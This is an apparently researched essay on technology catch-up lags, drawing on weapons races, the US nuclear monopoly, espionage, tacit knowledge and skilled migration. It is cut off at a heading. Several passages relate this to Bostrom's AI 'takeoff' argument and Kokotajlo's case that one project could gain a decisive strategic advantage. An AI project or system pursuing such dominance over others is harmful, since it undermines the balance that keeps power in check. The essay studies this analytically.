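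The American result may not contradict the earlier finding that imitation costs about 65% as much as innovation and takes 70% as long, because the two studies made different comparisons. The 1981 study compared an imitator with the original inventor of the same product. The 1988 study compared a firm's projects based on outside technology with its in-house projects, which were different products and may have been easier or harder. Even so, the Japanese firms' much larger savings suggest that the 70% figure depends on who is copying. The Japanese firms were no faster than the Americans when they used their own technology, so a rival's record of invention also seems to be a poor guide to how fast it can copy.

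## How quickly have major weapons spread among great powers?

Governments, like companies, try to match what their rivals have, as the United States and the Soviet Union did throughout the Cold War. In six of their races, the follower took between one month and five years to match the leader, according to dates Bostrom compiled in *Superintelligence*. The last three columns show when other powers reached the same point.

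| System | Criterion | First | Second | Lag | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | First test | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 months | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | First test of a "true" fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1955 | 36 months | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Satellite | First launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months | 1971 | 1965 | 1970 |
| Human spaceflight | First person launched | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month | None by 2014 | None by 2014 | 2003 |
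| Intercontinental missile | Deployment, with a range above 5,000 km | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | Entry into service | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | 1979 | 1985 | 2007 |

Bostrom gives the criteria for hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles in his notes, and the other criteria are those that best fit his dates. He calls the lags very approximate and warns that they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

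The lags in Bostrom's table depend on which events count as matching the leader. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with fusion reactions in 1953, less than a year after the first American test. The table lists that date, but its 36-month lag is measured to a 1955 test of the first Soviet bomb to get most of its power from fusion. The one-month lag in human spaceflight counts an American flight that did not reach orbit. The first American orbited the Earth ten months after the first Soviet cosmonaut did. Britain's date for intercontinental missiles is the year it acquired Polaris missiles from the United States, so it reflects an ally's willingness to sell.

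The atomic lag also changes if we count bombs instead of tests. According to figures in *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019), a book about confrontations between nuclear and non-nuclear states, the American stockpile passed the Soviet Union's 1951 total of 29 around 1948, when it grew from 13 to 50. By that measure, the Soviet Union was about three years behind. But the United States had nearly 300 bombs by mid-1950, about ten times the Soviet total for 1951.

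### Bostrom's inference

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. He wanted to know whether one AI project could leave all the others behind during a "takeoff", his term for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, he argued, two projects are very unlikely to go through it at the same time, because the usual lag is longer. If it lasts decades, several projects probably will, and if it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

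Bostrom thinks lags have shortened over the centuries. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Surveillance and globalisation may shorten lags further, but he expects a lower limit, because even a rival that watches the leader closely may need many months to abandon its own approach for a better one.

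He also suggests that mathematical inventions may resemble AI more than bombs do, because new mathematics needs no new factories. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered two of its most important methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s and kept them secret.

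Six races between the same two superpowers are not much evidence for a typical lag. The shortest lags also have little to do with copying. Nobody could design and build a space rocket in four months, so the United States must have been well on the way to a satellite before the Soviet Union launched one. In such cases, the lag only measures how far apart two parallel projects finished. The lags were three to five years for the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the multiple-warhead missile, where the follower had time to learn from the leader's success. Soviet spies helped with the atomic bomb.

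A lag of that length matters more when weapons improve quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. By "obsolete" he means that a single new ship could defeat the combined fleet of old ones. He also believes that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier.

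Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and the claim about single ships is probably exaggerated. But if he is even roughly right, a ten-year naval lead could have been overwhelming in the nineteenth century. In practice, no state got far enough ahead to dominate, because there were always at least a few leading powers that kept one another in check.

### States that never caught up

A table of lags can include only technologies that at least two countries eventually acquired, which makes catching up seem faster and more certain than it is. The six lags in Bostrom's table average 26 months. If the Soviet Union had tried and failed to build a multiple-warhead missile, the table would have omitted that system and the average would have been 19 months, even though the Soviet Union would have done worse.

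The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt aircraft carrier warfare and failed, according to the political scientist Michael Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Because the attempt failed, a table of lags has no number for this case.

The gaps are much longer for countries other than the two superpowers. China launched a person into space 42 years after the Soviet Union and deployed multiple-warhead missiles 37 years after the United States. Of the ten countries that Bostrom lists, only three had launched a person by 2014. South Africa tested a rocket in 1989 but cancelled its satellite project in 1994.

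A missing date doesn't always mean that a country failed. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose to rely on an alliance with the United States instead. Counting them as failures would exaggerate the difficulty of catching up as much as leaving out the Soviet carriers understates it. A fair estimate would need a list of every country that seriously tried, including those that gave up.

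### Money and organisation

The Soviet Union deployed an intercontinental missile only four months after the United States, so a general lack of money or engineers cannot easily explain its failure with carriers. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that once states know about a military innovation, its spread depends mostly on how much money it requires and how much an armed force must change to use it. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*.

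How much a country must spend to adopt a military technology depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology also has civilian uses. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because businesses wanted to ship goods, and armies could then use the same lines to move troops. Stealth technology has only military uses and is expensive and complex, so few countries can copy it.

The organisational requirement is greatest when an innovation changes a force's view of its main task or threatens the status of its leading group, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. The innovation may also require new specialists and new rules for promotion. Horowitz defines a military innovation as a new way of fighting, which may come long after the equipment. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the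 Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and supply forces quickly.

The theory predicts that costly innovations requiring little reorganisation will favour rich, established powers, and that cheap but disruptive ones will help newer organisations gain on older ones. Horowitz tested the second prediction on suicide bombing, which al-Qaeda adopted while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. A costly innovation can also help a newcomer if it makes the leader's existing equipment less valuable. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the dreadnought battleship helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

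Aircraft carriers are costly and disruptive, so the theory predicts that few countries will adopt them. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its officers were committed to the battleship and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for its guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They used carriers as mobile airfields that could strike on their own, and so overtook the British.

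Later followers found carrier warfare hard to learn even after everyone knew how it worked. Crews have to operate the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, the Chinese navy had been working on this for two decades and was only beginning to become competent. Most other countries chose to threaten carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles instead of building carriers of their own.

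This fits the theory well, but the Soviet Union was mainly a land power and may simply have given carriers less priority than missiles. The British case is stronger evidence that organisation matters, because Britain had the technology first and still fell behind in using it.

Nuclear weapons are costly, but Horowitz considers the organisational barriers low, since even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. A country can spread the cost over many years, and even a small arsenal is worth having. The theory therefore predicts that major powers will acquire nuclear weapons first and that poorer states will follow as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience. The dates of the first tests broadly fit this prediction. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested a bomb by 1964, followed by India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

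But the theory is better at predicting which states can build nuclear weapons than which will. Many capable states never built them, and to explain this Horowitz has to add the option of relying on an ally.

Organisational capacity is also hard to measure. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international history and security, argue that Horowitz should have measured a terrorist group's flexibility by its size rather than its age. Horowitz himself warns of a similar problem with explanations based on military culture, because it can be hard to know whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried. A lack of capacity can't explain why a navy failed to adopt carriers if that failure is the only evidence of the lack.

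### The American nuclear monopoly

For 49 months, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it did not turn that lead into dominance. For most of that time it had few bombs. Avey puts the stockpile at two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

The United States at first had little capacity to deliver its atomic bombs. From 1946 to mid-1948, it had only about 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry one, all in a single group based in New Mexico, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. In 1948, a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for nuclear bombing, late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit the target. In 303 practice runs, about half of the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet (three kilometres)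 from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy it. Being able to use the bomb in a war therefore required a great deal of reorganisation, even if possessing one did not.

Secrecy made planning even harder. One early war plan called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities when the stockpile held nine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed that many bombs would be available.

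The Soviet army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. The United States had the equivalent of two divisions in Germany. In November 1948, President Truman approved a policy document estimating that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months. American planners therefore expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry over a long campaign, and then raise an army to retake Europe or threaten Russia. They did not think atomic bombing alone would win the war.

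Some people proposed using the monopoly to prevent rivals from getting the bomb. Bostrom recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated threatening the Soviet Union with war, and that the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking it soon. Gentile, writing on American postwar planning, finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it conflicted with the American ideal of never striking first.

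The United States officially tried a more peaceful approach. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly and placed uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could easily have outvoted it.

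The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from challenging the United States either. In June 1948, the Soviet Union cut off land access to the western sectors of Berlin, which American, British and French forces occupied. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what it wanted.

Avey argues that American bombs made Soviet leaders cautious. They left the air routes to Berlin open, did not prepare for a wider war and accepted a political defeat when they could have escalated. But Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that they weighed a nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin. Stalin remarked in 1950 that even a few atomic bombs could destroy Moscow. Fear of the bomb also made Soviet leaders less willing to compromise in negotiations, since they did not want to seem intimidated.

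Nuclear monopolies have failed to intimidate opponents in other cases too. Avey cites a count of 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. He argues that a state that used nuclear weapons would harm its own interests, for example by alienating allies or encouraging other countries to build their own. A non-nuclear state can therefore often fight a limited war without threatening its opponent enough to make nuclear use worthwhile.

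### Weakness or restraint

Scott Alexander attributes the outcome to restraint. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he writes that the United States could have bombed the Soviet Union and won "automatically", as von Neumann wanted to do in 1947, but that Americans "weren't psychos". An automatic victory seems implausible in 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs and about 30 aircraft to carry them. Avey judges that an atomic campaign before 1949 would have been no more destructive than the German invasion of 1941, which the Soviet Union survived. According to the National Security Archive, later internal American analyses concluded that nuclear weapons would not force the Soviet Union to surrender.

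Weakness is a less convincing explanation for American restraint towards the end of the period. The stockpile more than tripled between 1948 and 1949, and the first Soviet test did not end the American advantage. By June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could reach America only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. Ten months after losing its monopoly, the United States was therefore better able to carry out a nuclear attack than it had been during most of the monopoly, but it still did not attack.

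The stockpile may also have been small partly by choice. Bostrom's scenario for using the monopoly to dominate the world begins with an all-out effort to build more bombs. Truman at first hoped for international control and kept the weapons out of military custody in peacetime. A government bent on domination would presumably have tried to build more bombs sooner, although it is unclear how much faster it could have done so.

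Truman was more reluctant to start a nuclear war than to use the bomb in one. In September 1948, he approved a policy that the United States must be ready to use atomic weapons if war came. He told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to make that decision, but would if necessary.

Scholars disagree about whether restraint of this kind was moral or practical. *Containing the Atom*, a study of the American official Paul Nitze, contrasts a "nuclear taboo" based on ideas and national identity with a tradition of non-use that grew out of calculations about material consequences and reputation. Moral and practical motives are hard to separate here because a first strike would have killed huge numbers of civilians and might also have led to the loss of Western Europe.

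Before 1949, the US nuclear lead was probably too small to win a quick victory over the Soviet Union. After that, the damage a war would do and reluctance to start one were more important reasons not to attack. A larger lead would have reduced both obstacles. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation at the press of a button without killing anyone, and he thinks a first strike would then be much more tempting.

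## How much does espionage shorten the gap?

Spies probably brought forward the first Soviet atomic bomb by six months to two years. The physicist Georgy Flerov, who worked on the bomb, said spying saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The Nuclear Museum also estimates that the material from Klaus Fuchs saved one to two years, while History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years. The Soviet test came 49 months after the American one. If these estimates are right, the lag would have been 55 to 73 months without espionage, so spying shortened it by between a tenth and a third.

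These estimates imply that without espionage, the Soviets would have tested a bomb between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. That is consistent with a 1946 forecast by American intelligence, which put a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The forecasters could not have allowed for Fuchs's spying, because decrypted Soviet cables exposed him only in 1949.

Participants in the Soviet project have argued over who deserves the credit. In the 1990s, some former intelligence officers said their information explained the Soviet success. Angry scientists responded by publishing the secret record of their own work, as History Today recounts. They admitted that intelligence had kept them off false trails but pointed out that it left them many questions to solve. Both groups, and Flerov, had reputations to protect. According to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*,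 Frank Close, who wrote a book about Fuchs, judges that the stolen information formed the basis of the Soviet project.

Close and Flerov could both be right, because a stolen design speeds up a project only as far as the other work allows. Flerov said Soviet scientists still had to work everything out, and the Soviet Union had to make its own conventional explosives, reactors and plutonium. The reactors couldn't produce plutonium without uranium, which was scarce. Suppose designing a bomb takes four years unaided and two with stolen documents, while producing the plutonium takes three and a half years either way. The documents save two years of design work but bring the bomb forward by only six months.

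### East German spies in West German industry

The estimates for the bomb are judgements about what would have happened to a single project. East Germany's industrial espionage allows a statistical test, because the records survived. The working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses a database in which the Stasi, the East German secret police, logged scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. The database contains 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. The median informant, out of 2,968, supplied four items, but one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

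The Stasi's evaluators gave each item a date, a source and several keywords, such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. This linked 151,627 items to at least one industry, and about two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics.

They then compared the flow of information with total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They tested whether an industry's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in the three years after a large inflow than after a small one. They adjusted for the size of the existing gap, changes that affected all industries, and each country's own research, measured roughly by patent applications. An extra 1.4 items per million euros of output, which would nearly double the average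 flow, reduced the ratio of West German to East German productivity by about 7%.

This correlation might understate or overstate the effect of spying. A burst of invention in West Germany would widen the gap and give spies more to steal, which would hide some of the benefit of spying. If the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, the benefit would look too large.

Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways. First, they used only the variation from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed with later priorities in mind. Second, they used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, which probably happened mostly for reasons unrelated to the Stasi's plans, such as retirement or job loss. The estimated effect was about a third larger with the first method and two and a half times as large with the second,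 although neither difference was statistically significant. As a further check, they compared West Germany with 18 other Western countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information. Only Luxembourg showed any relationship, a weak one in the opposite direction.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. That is equivalent to a gain of about 15% from espionage, as the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports. The estimate in Glitz and Meyersson's working paper was less than half as large, so the figure depends on the method. A 15% gain is about as much as productivity in the average East German industry grew in nine years.

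Even so, West German industry was still about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. In computers and electronics, the Stasi's main target, the ratio rose from 4.8 in 1972 to 5.2 in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

The historian Jonathan Zatlin argues in *Out of Sight* (2008) that the Stasi's technology smuggling was largely wasted because East German industry could not use what the spies brought home. He follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the Stasi's best technology smugglers, who obtained a laser-guided navigation system and chip designs from Toshiba. In 1985, Ronneberger and a colleague negotiated to buy 50,000 memory chips from a South Korean firm for about half of what East Germany's own chips cost. The firm agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on them. The colleague let slip that the main purpose was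 to "save face before the Politburo".

Zatlin is right that espionage did not close the gap in electronics, but Glitz and Meyersson's results suggest that East Germany would have fallen further behind without spies.

### Soviet shopping lists

The Soviet Union had a system for ordering Western technology. The CIA's *The Farewell Dossier* says that the KGB's technology spies took orders from the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the development of Soviet weapons, and from a state committee for science. Western governments learned the details in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel code-named "Farewell", gave French intelligence 4,000 documents about the system. France shared the material with the United States, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996).

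The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the orders worked. Weapons designers in 12 industries requested particular items, and the commission turned their requests into lists that gave each item a priority, a maximum price and an agency to obtain it. One list from the 1970s included technical documents on three models of the IBM 370 computer. The commission also approved more than 50,000 rubles (about $140,000) for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle, and more than 200,000 rubles for research on missile defence.

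Soviet agencies filled about a third of the requests each year, in whole or in part. From 1976 to 1980, they collected more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents. Soviet engineers used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents to improve weapons and other military hardware.

The Soviets estimated that some of these acquisitions saved them about 400 million rubles in research costs in 1980. The commission set aside more than that for acquisitions each year, roughly half a billion rubles, but it probably did not spend it all, since most requests went unfilled. The savings are also uncertain, because Soviet managers tended to exaggerate them, while the estimates left out capital costs and many of the acquisitions. The Pentagon considered the estimates conservative, but it was arguing for tighter controls on technology and had reason to stress Soviet successes.

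The Soviets also estimated that Western technology could cut up to two years from a weapons project at an advanced stage of research and up to five years from one at an early stage. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter, for example, saved an estimated five years in developing a radar for Soviet fighters.

Yet the total time needed to bring an advanced Soviet weapon into service stayed about the same. Espionage mainly made the weapons more sophisticated when they arrived. A Soviet fighter might enter service no earlier than it would have anyway, but with a better radar. Espionage could therefore narrow the technological gap without speeding up development.

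### When stolen information helps

Stolen information helped East German industries most when they were already close to the West German level. Glitz and Meyersson's working paper divides the cases into four equal groups by the size of the initial gap. An item of information had about six times as much effect in the group with the smallest gaps as in the group with the second-largest gaps. In the group with the largest gaps, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers in the more advanced industries could presumably make better use of what they received, as absorptive capacity would predict. Research on ordinary innovation has found larger returns in industries further behind, so this advantage of backwardness may not extend to stolen secrets.

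A few items seem to have produced most of the benefit. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it graded as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect per item. The grades were an imperfect guide to an item's benefit, though, because items with low grades also appeared to help, while those with middling grades did not.

Some of the most useful information a spy can provide is what not to try. Suppose a team has four equally promising approaches, only one of which works, and each takes a year to test. Testing them one at a time will take two and a half years on average. A spy who reports which one works will cut that to one year, even without supplying any drawings. Soviet atomic scientists benefited from this kind of guidance, and Western technology led Soviet weapons designers to change their approach in about a hundred projects a year.

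Followers also need the means to make what they have stolen. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China to the Byzantine Empire, and silk factories soon appeared across the eastern Mediterranean. The eggs were unusually easy to exploit because silkworms reproduce and make the silk themselves.

In the late eighteenth century, George Washington and Alexander Hamilton endorsed a programme to obtain the British textile industry's secrets (Kao and Tadepalli 2026, *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*). American spies in Britain looked for skilled workers as well as machines, because the machines needed people who could run and maintain them, according to the historian Doron Ben-Atar (quoted in Glitz and Meyersson).

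The requirements of copying a technology can outgrow a follower's abilities, as happened with computers in East Germany. By 1970, its engineers had reverse engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state firm Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. In 1986, the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and the Stasi's sources delivered manufacturing information and a sample in 1988. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, in an article reposted by OODA Loop, writes that East German espionage stopped working when the country tried to make advanced memory chips.

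### Effects on research

Stealing technology can reduce a follower's own research. In Glitz and Meyersson's working paper, the same increase in information that narrowed the productivity gap by 7% was followed by 0.16 fewer East German patent applications per million euros of output over three years, a drop of about half from the average of 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure, because an industry adapting stolen designs might have done plenty of research without producing anything it could patent.

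Glitz and Meyersson simulated what would have happened if East Germany had stopped spying and done more of its own research instead. The extra research would have made up for about a quarter of the lost productivity, so by this estimate espionage was worthwhile. It was also cheap. In the late 1980s, the Stasi's foreign intelligence service had an annual operating budget of about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks, while the American Economic Association puts the benefits at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The budget excludes what factories spent on using the information.

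The simulation probably understates the long-term harm, because it assumes that stolen information remains equally useful however little research the follower does. If a follower needs its own research to understand what it steals, each year it neglects that research will make later thefts less useful. Meyersson describes espionage as "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

The Soviet Union also remained dependent on Western technology. The number of requests to the Military-Industrial Commission grew by about 15% a year, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense doubted that the Soviets could rely less on the West without falling further behind. It attributed this dependence to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy in the Soviet system. If the office was right, the Soviet Union stole technology because it innovated poorly, and stopping the thefts would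 not have fixed that.

Espionage can also narrow a gap by slowing the leader down. Kao and Tadepalli studied 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage, most of them against American firms and for the benefit of China. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years. Failed attempts had no such effect. In one failed attempt, police arrested a technical director at the paint company Valspar before he could take its secrets to a competitor in Shanghai.

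American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over a decade, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of the world market grew. These industry-wide results are less certain than those for individual firms. The firms in the study may also have suffered more than most victims, since minor thefts are less likely to lead to prosecution or become public. East German espionage, by contrast, had no measurable effect on West German productivity, probably because firms in the two countries rarely competed for the same customers.

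## What do migrants, machines and manuals carry to a follower?

Stolen information helped East German industries most when they were already close to the West German level, so the value of a document seems to depend on what its readers already know. But documents can be insufficient even when the inventor publishes them willingly and the readers are experts. One example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The sociologist Harry Collins traced its spread in *The TEA Set* (1974).

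### Building a laser from the literature

A Canadian defence laboratory first operated a TEA laser in early 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. The inventors then published papers, spoke at conferences and received visitors from all over the world. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The laser cost only about £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

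Collins found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Two people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built a TEA laser. Collins also looked for laboratories working in isolation, by sending a questionnaire to every British physics department and checking grant applications and citations, but found none.

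The problem was partly that scientists held information back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors had to know what to ask.

Even inventors who shared openly could not explain everything, because they did not know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant. Another design came with equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one British laboratory found impossible. A second British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers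 worked. Collins thinks the first British laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the others.

Collins acknowledges that he chose a new experimental technique, where unwritten knowledge probably matters more than usual. The need for such knowledge also did little to delay rivals who were already working on the problem. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser.

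### Nuclear weapons designers

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that tacit knowledge matters for nuclear weapons too, so the world could lose the ability to make them. They say the physics would survive in textbooks, but if everyone stopped designing weapons for about two generations, the last experienced designers would die without passing on their skills. A country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it.

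Their first evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the original task. According to the version of their study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of them purified plutonium, which the plan had not included, but many worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

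MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a physicist needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about 50 to 70 experienced designers. One tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which would have deprived them of practice, so they had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement.

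The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American plutonium bomb after receiving Fuchs's description, slightly longer than the United States had taken to invent it. The delay is weak evidence that tacit knowledge mattered, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and produce plutonium. The difficulties inside the design centre are stronger evidence. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, had to justify asking for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. His scientists had little manufacturing experience and struggled to cast large, uniform blocks of explosive and detonate them simultaneously. The project had to bring in senior engineers to solve these problems.

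Britain had several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took longer to build a bomb than the original project had. Its bomb differed significantly from the American one it had set out to copy, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*.

The first nuclear tests of the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have worked, even though most of these programmes had little personal contact with earlier ones. This is the strongest evidence that followers with enough time and money can re-create tacit knowledge without learning it from people who already have it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a crude bomb needs less tacit knowledge than a modern warhead, and that followers benefit from knowing roughly how hard the task is.

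A leader can also lose its own tacit knowledge if it stops practising. After the United States ended explosive testing, its weapons laboratories trained new designers with supercomputer simulations and with plutonium experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. But senior managers still say that the reliability of the weapons ultimately depends on expert judgement, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*

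### Huguenots in Prussia

If know-how is held by people, a country should gain when skilled people move there. In 1685, Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France, and about 200,000 Huguenots (French Protestants) fled. Between 16,000 and 20,000 of them went to Brandenburg-Prussia, a backward country of about 1.5 million people. They brought trades that were new there, such as printing on cotton and knitting stockings on a loom.

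Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, measured how the Huguenots' arrival affected Prussian textile production more than a century later. He combined immigration lists from 1700 with an 1802 survey of all 750 Prussian textile manufactories, and compared how much they produced with the same number of workers and looms and the same value of materials. For each percentage point of a town's population that had been Huguenot in 1700, its manufactories produced about 1.5% more. Huguenots averaged 5.8% of the population in the towns that took them in, which implies a gain of nearly 9%.

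Huguenots might have settled in towns that were going to prosper anyway. Hornung therefore used the fact that Prussia's rulers steered them to towns that had lost many people in the Thirty Years' War (1618 to 1648). He argues that these losses, many of them from plague, had little to do with a town's economic prospects. Using only the differences in settlement that the losses predict, he found an effect about twice as large. This larger figure is uncertain because it is based on only 57 towns, and the losses in those towns predicted settlement only weakly. Hornung also accepts that his result may apply only to places with unused economic potential, such as half-empty towns.

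The gain came slowly. Many of the first Huguenot manufactories made luxury goods that few Prussians could buy, and they closed when their subsidies ran out. But the government often required the owners to train local apprentices, who kept the skills after the businesses failed. By the end of the eighteenth century, a town's current share of Huguenots no longer had a clear relationship with productivity, presumably because local people had learned what the immigrants knew. But the knowledge did not spread far, since even in 1802 manufactories further from a Huguenot settlement were less productive.

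### German Jewish chemists in the United States

Skilled immigrants can also help a country that already has a strong industry. In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics, and about 2,400 of them had fled by 1944. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studies the effect on American chemistry by comparing patents by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. This comparison avoids crediting immigration with any rise in patenting that was common to all the fields where German chemists worked.

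American patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Chemists in fields already growing in the United States may have been more likely to move there, so Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields of all chemists the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they went. They again found a substantial increase. The émigrés attracted new researchers to their fields, much as the Huguenots had trained apprentices, but American chemists already working in those fields did not become more productive.

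The figure covers only patented chemistry. It leaves out the émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, because their research was secret and they rarely patented it.

### Laws against leaving

Leading countries have often tried to keep their skilled workers at home. In 1719, Britain forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country and set penalties for trying to recruit them. Parliament was mainly concerned about iron founders and watchmakers at first, and about textiles later in the century, when it also banned the export of important tools and machines.

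John Holker, an English supporter of the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French government for several decades, getting round British restrictions on taking tools and skilled workers abroad. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts how he obtained samples and tools and persuaded experienced English workmen to move to France. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States and built spinning machinery there largely from memory. Customs officers could search a ship for machines or drawings, but they had no way to search for what Slater remembered. Companies and governments face the same difficulty today when researchers move between AI laboratories.

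Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used Board of Trade records to trace how Britain restricted the emigration of technicians and the export of machinery between 1780 and 1843. Officials showed great ingenuity, but the restrictions became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Supporters of free trade eventually persuaded Parliament to abolish them.

France had also failed to stop emigration, even with harsher penalties. Huguenots who tried to leave risked life imprisonment, slavery or death, and 200,000 left anyway. Britain's bans may still have delayed its rivals, even though many people broke them. A single emigrant like Slater can start a factory, but an industry needs many skilled workers, and the bans may have made them harder and more expensive to recruit. No one knows how much longer Britain would have kept its lead if the bans had worked, or how much sooner it would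 have lost it without them.

### The deportation of Qian Xuesen

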